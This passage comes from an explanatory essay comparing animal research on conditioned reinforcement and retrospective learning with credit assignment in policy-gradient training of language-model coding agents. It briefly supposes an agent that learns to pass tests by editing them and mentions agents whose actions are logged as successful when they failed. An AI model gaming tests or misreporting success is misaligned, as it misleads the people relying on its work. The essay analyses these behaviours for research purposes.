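Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez (2006), in *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate*, gave pigeons two such responses. Both could turn on a signal for the good periods, but at different rates, while the food stayed the same. The birds divided their observing responses roughly in line with the number of signals each produced. Animals divide their work between sources of food in much the same way, so the signals functioned like food in this experiment. This counts against delay reduction, which has no term for the number of signals when the food is constant.

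The conclusion changes if strength means persistence. *Behavioral momentum theory*, which John Nevin and others developed, measures the strength of a behavior by how well it survives disruption, such as feeding the animal before the session. In a 1990 experiment by Nevin and colleagues, pigeons earned food at the same scheduled rate in two situations but also received free food in one of them. They pecked more slowly in that situation, but their pecking was harder to disrupt, so a lower response rate does not necessarily mean less persistence.

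In 2005, Timothy Shahan and Christopher Podlesnik applied this test to observing responses, as Thrailkill (2013) describes in *Token reinforcement and resistance to change*. They made signals available about every 15 seconds in one situation and every 60 seconds in another, with equal food in both. The birds observed more often where signals were frequent, but observing declined equally in both situations when the experimenters fed the birds beforehand or stopped the food.

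In 2008, they set up situations in which the better signal came with less food. In the first experiment, free food in one situation made the signal there less informative. The birds observed less often, but their observing was more persistent, as it was in Nevin's experiment. In the second, they made good periods rarer in one situation, which made the signal there more valuable but reduced the food. The birds observed more often there, but less persistently. When the amount of food was equal, the value of the signal did not affect persistence. Persistence depended on the amount of food each time, which is the main evidence for Shahan's proposal that signals are a means to an end.

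### Choosing worse odds for better signals

Some animals choose options that give them less food, which they shouldn't do if they use stimuli as signposts to food. Ajuwon and colleagues review experiments in which pigeons and starlings prefer an option that gives them 80% less food, apparently because a signal shows immediately after the choice whether food is coming. The birds can't use this information because the outcome is already fixed. Rats have given up at least 20% of their food for such signals, although several other studies found that rats took the option with more food.

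One explanation is that uncertainty is unpleasant, so any news is rewarding. The other is that the signal for food is a conditioned reinforcer and attracts the animal more than the signal for no food repels it. To distinguish between these explanations, Ajuwon and colleagues trained 24 rats in three groups. Each rat chose between two levers that both led to food half the time, after a ten-second delay. Only the informative lever produced signals during the delay that indicated whether food was coming.

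For one group, different sounds signaled food and no food. Each of the other groups heard only one of these sounds, and silence signaled the other outcome. If only the food sound reinforces, rats that never heard it should not have preferred the informative lever. By the end, they chose it 90% of the time, compared with 98.8% for rats that heard only the food sound and 99.8% for rats that heard both.

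This result seems to support the information account, but the rats without a good-news sound learned their preference more slowly. If information alone mattered, good and bad news should have worked equally well. These rats also put their heads into the food tray more during the silence before food than during the sound before no food, so the silence itself had probably become a signal for food. Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that conditioned reinforcement could explain all their results, though they think reducing uncertainty probably plays some part too.

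Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016) argue in *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* that choice depends on how well a signal predicts food when it appears, and hardly on how often it appears. This would explain why a rare but perfectly reliable signal can outweigh a large loss of food. The form of the signal also matters. In *Effects of methamphetamine on signalled probability in rats using concurrent chains*, a flashing light that signalled food did not draw rats to the poorer option, possibly because its position changed between sessions.

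These choices are hard to explain if a signal is only a guide to food. Ajuwon and colleagues suggest that such choices could have evolved because a wild animal that learns its prey will escape can save time by abandoning the chase. In the laboratory, the rat or pigeon has to wait anyway.

### The reply from those who think signals strengthen

The most direct evidence that stimuli can strengthen behavior still comes from new-response tests, in which rats press an unfamiliar lever just for a light and a tone. The signpost view can explain this result only if the rat keeps treating the light as a sign that food is near, and so keeps working where it appears, even though no food comes during the test.

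Defenders of strengthening also have some evidence from persistence. In 1981, Nevin and colleagues gave pigeons two chains, one of which ended with longer access to food. The first link of that chain was harder to disrupt than the first link of the other. In both chains, though, the first link was easier to disrupt than the last. Since the birds couldn't reach the food without completing the first link, this experiment can't separate the effect of the signal from that of the food.

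Thrailkill used tokens to get around this. Pigeons pecked a key to earn small boxes on a touchscreen, then later pecked the boxes to exchange them for food. Tokens came faster in one situation than in another, and both led to the same exchange period. Feeding the birds beforehand disrupted pecking less where tokens came faster. The effect was small but consistent, and Thrailkill calls it weak support for strengthening. Bell, Gomez and Kessler (2008), in *Signals, resistance to change, and conditioned reinforcement in a multiple schedule*, added and removed signals during disruption tests and also concluded that their signals acted as conditioned reinforcers.

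Part of the disagreement is about the word "strength". *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* gives examples of researchers who use it for the rate of a behavior, its persistence or how quickly it starts. Signals clearly affect how often animals perform the behavior that produces them, but the evidence that signals make that behavior more persistent is weak. In the rat's chain, then, the light may well keep the rat pulling the cord at a good pace, while the food determines how long it would continue under difficulties.

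### Looking back from the reward

The second objection comes from neuroscientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who propose a model called *adjusted net contingency for causal relations* (ANCCR). In chaining, a rat that sees the light updates its estimate of what comes next, whereas in ANCCR, a rat that gets food works out what came before it.

Suppose that a tone sounds 100 times, juice follows ten of the tones, and juice never comes without a tone. An animal that learns retrospectively would go through these steps:

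1. It keeps a fading memory of recent events, including the tone.
2. When juice arrives, it checks whether the tone is still in memory and updates its estimate of how often juice is preceded by the tone. Here the estimate approaches 100%.
3. It separately keeps track of how often juice and tones occur overall, which is 10 to 100.
4. When the next tone sounds, it combines the two and expects juice with a probability of 100% × 10/100, or 10%.

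The last step is Bayes' rule, which converts a backward probability into a forward one:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The animal ends up with the same forward prediction as one that had simply counted how often juice followed the tone. But it stores something different, and different experiences change what it stores:

| Experience | Chaining | ANCCR |
| --- | --- | --- |
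| Tone, then no reward | The tone loses value | The expected reward rate falls, but the link between reward and tone survives |
| Reward without the tone | The tone's value stays the same | The link between reward and tone weakens |

The models also differ over longer sequences. In one-step chaining, the cord-pull gains value only after the light has gained some. In ANCCR, the rat may still remember both when the food arrives, so it can connect both with food at the same time. If the chain is too long for that, the rat needs to look back from an event earlier than the food. The theory allows an animal to look back from any "meaningful" event, not only reward. If the light could become such an event, it would function in ANCCR much like a conditioned reinforcer.

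### Ten times fewer rewards, ten times the learning

The most striking evidence for ANCCR concerns how much an animal learns from each reward. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone before each drop of sugar water. In daily sessions of about an hour, one group of 19 mice had 50 trials with about 60 seconds between them, and another group of 19 had six trials with about 600 seconds between them. A mouse counted as having learned once it began to lick reliably after the tone, before the sugar water came.

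Mice in the first group that learned took 94 trials on average, and mice in the second took 8.8. Both groups needed about the same total time. In effect, removing nine out of every ten rewards made no difference to how soon the mice learned. The same relationship held at other intervals, until the experimenters tried an hour:

| Wait between trials | Average number of trials to learn |
| --- | --- |
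| 30 s | 176 |
| 60 s | 94 |
| 300 s | 16.7 |
| 600 s | 8.8 |
| 3,600 s | 3.6 (the trend predicted 1.3) |

Mice showed a similar pattern when they learned to fear a tone that preceded a shock. When the time between shocks was tripled, they needed a third as many tone-shock pairings to learn.

ANCCR explains this through the window of experience an animal uses for its estimates. If the window is about an hour, the overall rates of tones and rewards are averages over an hour, and the backward probability has to cover the same hour for Bayes' rule to work. The animal updates that probability only when a reward arrives, so each reward should count for about a sixtieth of the estimate when there are 60 rewards an hour, and about a sixth when there are six.

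Burke and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. Mice with 60-second waits still learned slowly when they had only six trials a day, which rules out the daily number of rewards as the explanation. Leaving them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes didn't help either. Mice with 600-second waits still learned quickly, in about nine trials, when distracting tones filled the gaps. With two servings of chocolate milk in each gap, they needed 12 trials, slightly more than without the milk but far fewer than the 27 or so expected if every kind of reward counted equally.

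The researchers then fitted three models to the data. Over the settings they tried, the TD model and an older model of animal learning always needed more total time when rewards were further apart, but ANCCR did not. A TD model came much closer to the data when the researchers scaled its learning rate by hand to match the time between rewards, although ANCCR still fitted better. TD learning allows such a learning rate but does not require it, so the result is stronger evidence against a fixed amount of learning per reward than against TD errors as such.

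### What makes an animal unlearn

When a tone stops leading to food, animals stop responding to it, but they usually relearn quickly if the food returns. The basic chaining equations can't explain this, because in them a value that has fallen to zero must grow again from zero, as slowly as it did the first time. A common remedy is to assume that the animal infers that a hidden context has changed and stores the new experience separately, leaving the old memory intact.

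Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, taught mice that each of two tones, A and B, meant a 50% chance of sugar water. One group then heard only tone A, without reward, until they stopped licking. Another group also heard A without reward, but mixed with trials in which B was still rewarded. After the rewards for B had also stopped, the researchers restored the original arrangement. The first group relearned A within a few trials. The second took as long as it had the first time, and 40% of these mice never relearned it.

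According to ANCCR, the rewards after B weakened the old memory linking A to reward, because A had not preceded them. Hidden contexts might also explain the difference, if B's presence made the mice think they were still in the original context and should revise that memory. So Jeong and colleagues ran a group that heard only A, without reward, for five days and then only B, with its usual rewards, on later days. These mice had long since stopped responding to A when the rewards began, so on a hidden-context account the old memory should have stayed intact. They still relearned A slowly.

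### The dispute over extra rewards

Lechen Qian and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from experiments on *contingency degradation*. In these experiments, a cue leads to reward as often as before, but the experimenter adds rewards at other times, so reward depends less on the cue. Their mice first learned over five days that an odor preceded a reward. For the next five days, one group also received unannounced rewards between trials, while another received extra rewards that followed a second odor.

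The unannounced rewards reduced licking and dopamine activity in response to the first odor, but the announced ones did not. Qian and colleagues argued that this contradicts ANCCR, because in both groups the extra rewards came without the first odor and should have weakened the association equally. TD learning can explain the difference. Unannounced rewards make the time between trials more valuable, so the first odor brings a smaller increase in value. When a second odor announces the rewards, most of the credit goes to that odor, and the time between trials gains little value.

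Supporters of the retrospective account can reply that licking depends on the forward prediction and not directly on the stored association. Suppose that the first odor comes 100 times with 75 rewards, and the experimenters add 75 rewards elsewhere. The share of rewards preceded by the odor falls from 100% to 50%, but the number of total rewards per odor presentation doubles from 0.75 to 1.5. The forward prediction is the product of the two, so it stays at 75%, and licking could remain the same while the stored association weakens. This explains the result for the announced rewards, but the arithmetic is identical for the unannounced ones, so ANCCR needs something beyond Bayes' rule to explain why licking fell in that group.

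Jeong and colleagues have the better evidence on memory because they measured relearning and found that rewards after another tone slowed it. They also tested a recurrent neural network trained by TD learning, the kind of model that Qian's group favors, and it failed to reproduce their main result. But in their experiment tone A was no longer followed by reward, whereas Qian's group kept delivering rewards after the first odor throughout. A decisive experiment would add rewards signaled by another cue while the first odor was still followed by reward, and then test how quickly the mice relearned the first odor's link to reward after extinction.

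*Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* models a degradation experiment of this design with TD learning. If bursts of dopamine drive licking directly, as the title proposes, a mouse may lick less because the odor now causes a smaller burst rather than because it has unlearned anything.

### What dopamine recordings settle

Dopamine became central to this debate because its activity resembles a TD error. *Learning temporal relationships between symbols with Laplace Neural Manifolds* calls this connection one of the great triumphs of computational neuroscience, but says the account is under increasing strain. One difficulty is that dopamine sometimes ramps up steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though an error the animal could predict should have disappeared with learning.

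In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) showed when dopamine ramps occur. Mice heard an eight-second tone before receiving sugar water, and the tone either stayed at one pitch or changed steadily as the reward approached. The wait between trials averaged 8 or 55 seconds. Ramps appeared only when the tone changed and the wait was short, and they appeared or disappeared within a day of a change in conditions. Mice that ran down a virtual hallway for their reward also showed ramps only when the waits were short.

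ANCCR had predicted this. In the model, the animal's memory is shorter when events come quickly, so each new pitch adds information about how close the reward is. TD theorists have explanations for ramps too. For example, if a mouse is unsure how far away the reward is, each new sight or sound can correct its estimate and produce another prediction error.

The recordings do establish some facts that any theory has to fit. In the experiment by Burke and colleagues, dopamine began responding to the tone after 36 trials when waits were short and 3.6 when they were long, well before the mice started licking. Jeong and colleagues showed that dopamine at the moment of reward has a causal role. When they used light to silence dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward that followed tone B, the mice later relearned tone A quickly, as if the rewards had never damaged the memory.

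They don't establish which calculation the brain performs, since a TD model with different states or a different learning rate can often produce the same signal. In most of these experiments, the tone and the sugar water also came regardless of what the mouse did, so the recordings show how a tone comes to predict a reward, but not whether the tone would strengthen an action that produced it.

### What the rivals predict for an artificial agent

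Suppose a message saying "build succeeded" usually appears partway through the coding agent's successful runs. If the message is a conditioned reinforcer, the agent should become more likely to do whatever produces it. If it is a signpost, the agent should use it to decide what to do next. We could test which it is with Davison and Baum's method, by making the message more common on the path that leads to failure. An agent that uses the message as a signpost should turn away from that path once it has learned the new relationship, while an agent that the message reinforces should keep returning until the message loses its value. The signpost account is so far only an inference from pigeons, but it is plausible for language models because the message stays in the text the model reads, and the model can use it as evidence even if the message never reinforced the behavior that produced it.

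Under delay-reduction theory, a message should also matter more when it appears after a long stretch without progress. A critic with discounting or a penalty per step would behave this way, because the message would then raise its value estimate more. For a trained language model, this too is only an inference.

Retrospective learning predicts that an agent would learn ten times as much from each success if successes were ten times rarer. An ordinary TD or policy-gradient program with a fixed learning rate has no rule that makes this adjustment. Engineers could add one, and some methods for language-model agents already assign credit in hindsight, but the mouse result gives no reason to expect the effect in a program without such a rule. ANCCR also implies that an agent whose memory covers the whole run should learn early and late steps together, but this too is only an inference.

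The retrospective view makes a less obvious prediction about how to remove a habit. Suppose the coding agent has learned to make tests pass by editing them. If the trainer only stops rewarding this, a retrospective learner would stop doing it but would quickly pick it up again if it were ever rewarded. To remove the habit properly, the trainer would have to reward successful runs that don't include it. So far, this is an inference from research on mice, and a language model might respond differently because training it on honest repairs also changes many of its other behaviors.

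## The view that policy gradients need no conditioned reinforcers

Chaining and ANCCR differ on when an animal learns, but in both the animal stores something about the events that come before food. Policy-gradient training does not need such a record, because it can apply the final reward directly to every action in the run. The methods researchers now use most often for language-model agents work this way and have no critic, so nothing in the training corresponds to the light. This is the strongest reason to doubt that chaining describes how such agents learn.

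### From one reward to every action

An agent's policy depends on its *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the model, written θ. The agent's average reward is

J(θ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ)

where τ is a complete run, P(τ) is the probability that the agent produces it, R(τ) is its reward, and the sum covers every possible run. The trainer wants the *gradient* ∇J, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the average reward fastest.

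Nobody can list every possible run, but a trainer can sample some. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so

∇J = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ)

This is an average over runs, weighted by how often each occurs, so the trainer can estimate it by running the agent and averaging the results.

The probability of a run is a long product: the probability of the first action, times the probability of what the computer returns, times the probability of the second action, and so on. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The computer's responses then drop out, because the model's parameters don't affect how the computer responds to a given action. This leaves

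∇J = average of R(τ) × [∇log π(a₁|s₁) + ∇log π(a₂|s₂) + …]

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Each term in the brackets is the change that would make one action more likely, and the same reward multiplies all of them. This method is called REINFORCE, and Ronald Williams published it in 1992. The formula contains no value for any state along the way.

### Three steps learned at once

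Suppose the coding agent has one right and one wrong action at each of its three steps and starts by choosing at random. At first, it succeeds in 1 run out of 8. At each step, the policy has a preference score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities using softmax with β = 1.

∇log π raises the score of the action the agent took by 1 − p, where p is that action's probability, and lowers the other action's score by the same amount. After the first success, with a learning rate of 1, the right action's score at each step rises by 0.5 and the wrong action's falls by 0.5. The gap between them is now 1, which gives the right action a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The probabilities of finding the file, editing it and running the tests all rise from 0.50 to 0.73 at once, and the chance of success rises from 12.5% to 39%.

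An actor-critic that learns from one-step TD errors starts at the end of the chain instead. The table shows the probability of the right action if the agent happens to succeed three times in a row, with the critic's learning rate at 0.5 as in the earlier example:

| Successes so far | REINFORCE, every step | Actor-critic, finding the file | Actor-critic, editing | Actor-critic, running the tests |
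| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The actions improve in the same order as the state values did in that example, so the search doesn't improve until the third success.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

REINFORCE's gradient estimates are noisy. If a trainer gave a reward of 10 for a failure and 11 for a success, every run would make its own actions more likely, and the difference between good and bad runs would show only after very many runs. To reduce this noise, the trainer subtracts a number called a *baseline* from every reward. A baseline that is the same for every run doesn't change the gradient on average, because the probabilities of all runs add up to 1 and so the pushes from a constant reward cancel out. The average reward is a natural choice.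 *Learning Algebraic Recombination for Compositional Generalization* (2021) uses REINFORCE with this baseline and credits it to a 2001 paper by Weaver and Tao.

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the average from a group of attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns a reward of Rᵢ, its *advantage*, meaning how much better it did than expected, is

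Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of eight attempts succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, and each failure gets −0.38. These figures use the population standard deviation, as *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) does. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) uses the sample version, which would give 2.47 and −0.35. In that setup, every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote, including its reasoning and commands, receives the advantage of its attempt, while text the computer returned receives none.

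A failed attempt may contain good steps, and GRPO penalizes those too. Suppose the eight attempts cover each of the eight possible sequences once. The right search then appears once with an advantage of 2.65 and three times with −0.38, for a total of about 1.51. The wrong search appears four times with −0.38, for a total of −1.51. Averaged over the eight attempts, with a learning rate of 1, the update raises the probability of the right action at every step from 0.50 to 0.59. Comparing attempts within the group therefore separates good steps from bad ones in this case, without estimating the value of any step.

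If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task.

### The weakest step gains most

Giving every step the same credit doesn't mean that every step improves equally. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of the right action at the three steps, and suppose that success requires all of them, so that the success probability is P = p₁p₂p₃. A small increase in the right action's score at step k raises pₖ in proportion to pₖ(1 − pₖ). Because P is pₖ times the other two probabilities, the expected gradient for step k is

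P × (1 − pₖ)

P is the same for all three steps, so their gradients differ only in how often the agent fails at each step. If the agent finds the right file 90% of the time, makes the right edit 50% of the time and remembers to run the tests 80% of the time, P is 0.36, and the gradients are 0.036, 0.18 and 0.072. The gradient for editing is five times as large as the one for searching. If searching were the 50% step instead, it would have the largest gradient, even though it is the furthest from the reward.

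Under GRPO, decisive choices and inert interface tokens receive the same advantage, but the formula also shows that their updates can differ. This qualifies a common complaint, made in *What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), that they receive the same update. If the model already had a 99.9% probability of writing a token, that probability hardly changes. If a step has two equally good options, their probabilities don't shift on average because the rewards and penalties cancel, although chance can still shift them when groups are small.

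An accurate critic would leave these averages unchanged. To reach step k, the agent must get the earlier steps right, and the right action at step k is better than the wrong one by the probability of getting all the later steps right. Multiplying these together again gives P × (1 − pₖ). The backward order in the table therefore comes from a critic that starts untrained and learns one state at a time. A critic that learned much faster than the policy would produce hardly any backward order.

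The prediction that the least reliable step improves fastest is so far only an inference for language-model agents. In the derivation, each step has its own scores, but a language model produces every step with the same parameters, so practice at editing may also make it better or worse at searching.

### What trainers use for agents

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls GRPO a common foundation for training agents, and *Learning to Explore* (2026) calls it widely used. The credit can cover a very long run. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, cites a software-engineering setup in which agents took about 64 turns and used about 131,000 tokens per task. Many newer methods keep GRPO's group comparison and add credit for individual steps. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment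 for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this without a critic.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial coding agent that the company trained with a policy gradient on groups of attempts. When a task involves more text than the model can read at once, the model summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries. A summary that keeps the right details becomes more likely because the task later succeeds, even though writing it brought no immediate reward. In chaining, the summary would first have to acquire value of its own.

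Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because that can inflate trivial differences. If seven attempts earned 1.00 and an eighth earned 0.99 because of a small style penalty, dividing would give the eighth an advantage of −2.65. Besides rewarding correctness, Cursor gives smaller rewards for coding style, communication and tool use.

This evidence comes from published research and one commercial product. It doesn't establish which methods the largest AI companies use for models whose training they don't describe.

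### What PPO's critic brings back

*Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO) is the older standard, and companies used it in 2022 and 2023 to train chatbots on human preferences. It is an actor-critic method that limits how far one batch of runs can change the policy. With a 20% limit, a run stops making an action more likely once the action's probability is 20% higher than when the agent took it. GRPO keeps this limit but removes the critic.

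PPO usually calculates the advantage of an action from the critic's TD errors:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

This is *generalized advantage estimation*, in which λ controls how far back credit reaches, much as it does for eligibility traces. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied the method to a model that writes programs token by token and receives feedback from a compiler.

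The effect is clearest in a failed run of the coding agent that always finds the right file but botches half of its edits. In a GRPO group where half of the attempts succeed, every token in a failed attempt gets an advantage of −1, including the tokens of the correct search. With an accurate critic and λ at 0, the botched edit gets −0.5 and the other steps get 0, as in the earlier actor-critic example. In a successful run, the rise in learned value strengthens the edit that produced it, as a conditioned reinforcer would.

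How much of this comes back depends on λ. With λ at 1 and no discounting, the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate for the current state. The search in the failed run then also gets an advantage of −0.5, because the critic's estimate was 0.5 when the agent began.

GRPO's group mean is also a value estimate, but only for the start of the task. It can't rise when the agent opens the right file, so it can't reinforce that action. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO uses the same starting estimate as the baseline for the whole run, however much the agent's prospects have changed.

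Trainers accept this largely because critics require a lot of computing resources. Tan and colleagues note that a critic comparable in size to the language model takes a lot of memory, makes training less stable, and tends to give biased estimates when runs are long and rewards are rare. According to *Mosaic* (2026), another advantage of GRPO is that bad value estimates can't mislead the agent.

The results differ outside language models. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) tested GRPO on classical reinforcement learning tasks and found that critic-free methods did much worse than PPO on long tasks that didn't end early when the agent failed. Critic-free methods could do well on short tasks such as CartPole, a version of the pole-balancing problem that Sutton, Barto and Anderson solved with a critic. So a critic can still matter a great deal, and GRPO may be popular because language models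 already know how to do much of a task before reward training starts.

PPO uses its critic only during training, so a trained agent working on a bug chooses its actions without the critic's value estimates. Even an agent that learned through something like conditioned reinforcement may therefore have no estimate of its own progress, unless its network has formed one independently.

### Whether a network estimates its own success

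The main reply to the policy-gradient view is that a network may learn to estimate how promising a state is without a critic. Such an estimate would help an agent choose when to continue and when to start again, so training on final rewards alone could favor agents that form one.

Some evidence of this kind comes from a model that had not been trained with rewards for the task. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 3 70B a small text game. In each round, the model first chose left or right, which led to an "apple" or an "orange" state but never brought a reward. A second choice then brought a reward. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the earlier rounds in its prompt.

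Llama often found the best sequence within 30 rounds. Q-learning described its choices better than a rule that counted only immediate rewards, which can't learn the first step of a chain. The researchers then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature's activity correlated with the Q-learning model's TD errors at 0.58. When the researchers switched this feature off, Llama earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off a feature unrelated to TD errors did not make its choices less like Q-learning.

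Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value estimates in models as they solved problems. They trained a *probe*, a small network that estimates a quantity from a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They then removed the inputs that the probe relied on least. The probe predicted about as well with less than 1% of the neurons in a layer, and they named these neurons "value neurons".

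They also looked for TD errors. They divided each written solution into paragraphs and had the model finish the problem several times from the end of each one to estimate its chance of success at that point. The change from one paragraph to the next served as the TD error. A second probe predicted these changes from a similarly small set of neurons, the "dopamine neurons". In one example, a neuron's activity peaked when the model found a key step, and in another it dropped when the model made a logical mistake. When the researchers used the probe to choose among four candidate paragraphs at a time, accuracy on a set of math problems averaged 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. They trained and tested the probe only on changes of more than 30 percentage points in the chance of success, so it may not detect small steps forward.

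Xu and colleagues tested whether the value neurons matter by setting 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero. When they removed value neurons, accuracy on the math problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried, while removing random neurons left it at 74.6%. Removing value neurons from one of these layers hardly affected the model's recall of facts.

The drop shows that these neurons are important for reasoning, but not that this is because they carry value. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some may just be neurons with unusually high activity, and they call their evidence preliminary. In one layer, removing neurons that a standard pruning method selected also caused a drop of 27 percentage points, though removing the value neurons there caused a larger drop of 61.6 points.

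### Progress or difficulty

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded two models working as coding agents in 22,714 attempts at 1,231 software tasks. They ran the tests after every edit and trained probes to predict the results from the model's internal activity. They scored the probes by *AUC*, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

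The probes predicted, with an AUC of up to 0.83, whether the current code would pass all its tests. They also predicted the state of the code many steps later. For one model, the AUC fell from 0.77 to about 0.55 when predicting 25 steps ahead on one set of tasks, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on another. At 50 steps it was still slightly above chance. The information the probes found looks much like the value of a state in the coding agent's chain, though the network has no separate critic.

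However, a probe could achieve such scores by recognizing hard tasks. In an example from *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempted two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate scores 0.90 across all 20 attempts but 0.50 within either task, because every attempt at a task gets the same prediction.

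They then reused part of Silva and colleagues' data to compare successes and failures by the same model on the same task. After one to ten turns, their probes' average AUC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. For the second model, the data were enough to rule out an AUC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker signal. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) found the same in written reasoning, where an early probe scored 0.85 across problems but did no better than chance among attempts at the same problem.

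The same doubt applies to the value neurons. When Xu and colleagues read them before the model had written anything, their average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. This objection applies less to the paragraph-by-paragraph TD errors, because the question stays the same throughout a solution.

These negative results cover only the start of a run, when a coding agent may have done little more than read files and there may be little progress to represent. Over complete runs in the same data, visible features such as message lengths and errors separated successes from failures on the same task with an AUC of 0.656. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also used linear probes, which can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a small neural network predicted a reasoning model's success with an AUC of 0.76,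 compared with 0.64 for a linear probe, although these predictions were across different questions rather than within the same task.

A model's internal activity seems to reflect whether its latest step worked. *Claim Laundering* (2026) tested agent models on actions that were recorded as successful whether or not they had succeeded. Probes of the model's internal activity could often distinguish real successes from false ones, even when the model's own output score didn't reflect the difference.

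### A signpost inside the model

There is therefore good evidence that language models carry information about their chance of success, but it is uncertain how much of that information concerns progress within a run. To act as a conditioned reinforcer, it would also have to strengthen the action that came before it. GRPO computes the advantage only from the group's final rewards, so a rise in the model's internal estimate can't give the preceding action extra credit. At most, the estimate can help the model decide what to do next, which makes it more like the signpost in the debate about animals than the click that a dog will work for.

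Even this use is unproven for coding agents. Silva and colleagues note that a probe shows what information is present, not whether the agent acts on it. Experimenters could test this by shifting the agent's internal activity in the direction the probe associates with success and seeing whether the agent edits differently, for example by stopping too early.

Learning within a single run may be an exception. Llama's parameters didn't change during the two-choice game, yet a signal resembling a TD error affected its later choices. A coding agent that tries several approaches in one long run might similarly repeat whatever led to a "build succeeded" message, even though GRPO gave the message no value. This is only an inference so far, because Llama's game had two choices per round and stated the rewards in the text.

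## Two views of what a trained agent comes to pursue

When the coding agent passes its tests, GRPO strengthens its reasoning along with its commands. The reward is the same whether that reasoning was about the user's program, making the tests pass, or what the grader checks. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) similarly argues that the main theories of trained agents' motives all describe agents that would behave in ways reinforcement learning favors.

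According to one theory, the agent ends up with many proxy goals, each tied to situations in which pursuing it once led to reward. According to another, a capable agent learns to represent reward, or success in training, and pursues it.

### Reward as a cause and not a goal

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that "reward is not the optimization target" of agents trained with methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. The policy-gradient formula uses reward only to scale the changes to the agent's parameters, and does not give the agent a concept of reward or a desire for it.

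Turner imagines a trainer who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot is processing information about trash while it works, so the reward strengthens the computations for recognizing trash and picking it up. The robot later learns what the button does and could press it, but its training has never strengthened any tendency to act for the sake of the button. Pressing it would also train the robot to press buttons, and less trash would end up in the can.

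Turner responds to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects as much as it favors getting reward.

Some reinforcement learning methods provably reach the policy with the most reward, but the proofs require the agent to try everything. Turner points out that if the proofs applied to people, we would all end up crossing the world for cocaine, because its high reward would spread back through every state on the way there. This doesn't happen to people who never try cocaine, because they never get those updates.

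### A lollipop at the end of a chain

*Shard theory*, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, extends this argument to how people and artificial agents acquire values. A *shard* is a set of computations that past reinforcement has strengthened and that activates in situations like those where it formed. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* recounts their original example, in which a baby who enjoys juice learns to grab the pouch, to move around looking for it, and to model where it might be.

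David Udell works through a similar case in *Shard Theory* (2022). A baby moves at random until a lollipop lands on its tongue. The sugar triggers innate reinforcement, which strengthens whatever the brain was computing just before, such as "reach for the red disk in the middle of view". Later, the baby happens to cry, and a lollipop comes close enough to set off the reaching:

| Situation | Action | Result |
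| --- | --- | --- |
| No lollipop in view | Cry | A red disk comes close |
| Red disk in view | Reach for it | Sugar |

This is a behavior chain, and the baby learns the last step first. The red disk is a discriminative stimulus for reaching.

It is less clear that the disk is a conditioned reinforcer. In the chaining equations, the sight of the lollipop gains value and then strengthens the crying that produced it. In Udell's account, the sugar strengthens the crying and the reaching together. He suggests the brain might credit whatever it began computing in the last 30 seconds, a window close to Hull's estimate of how long an action's trace lasts. This way of assigning credit resembles REINFORCE more than TD learning.

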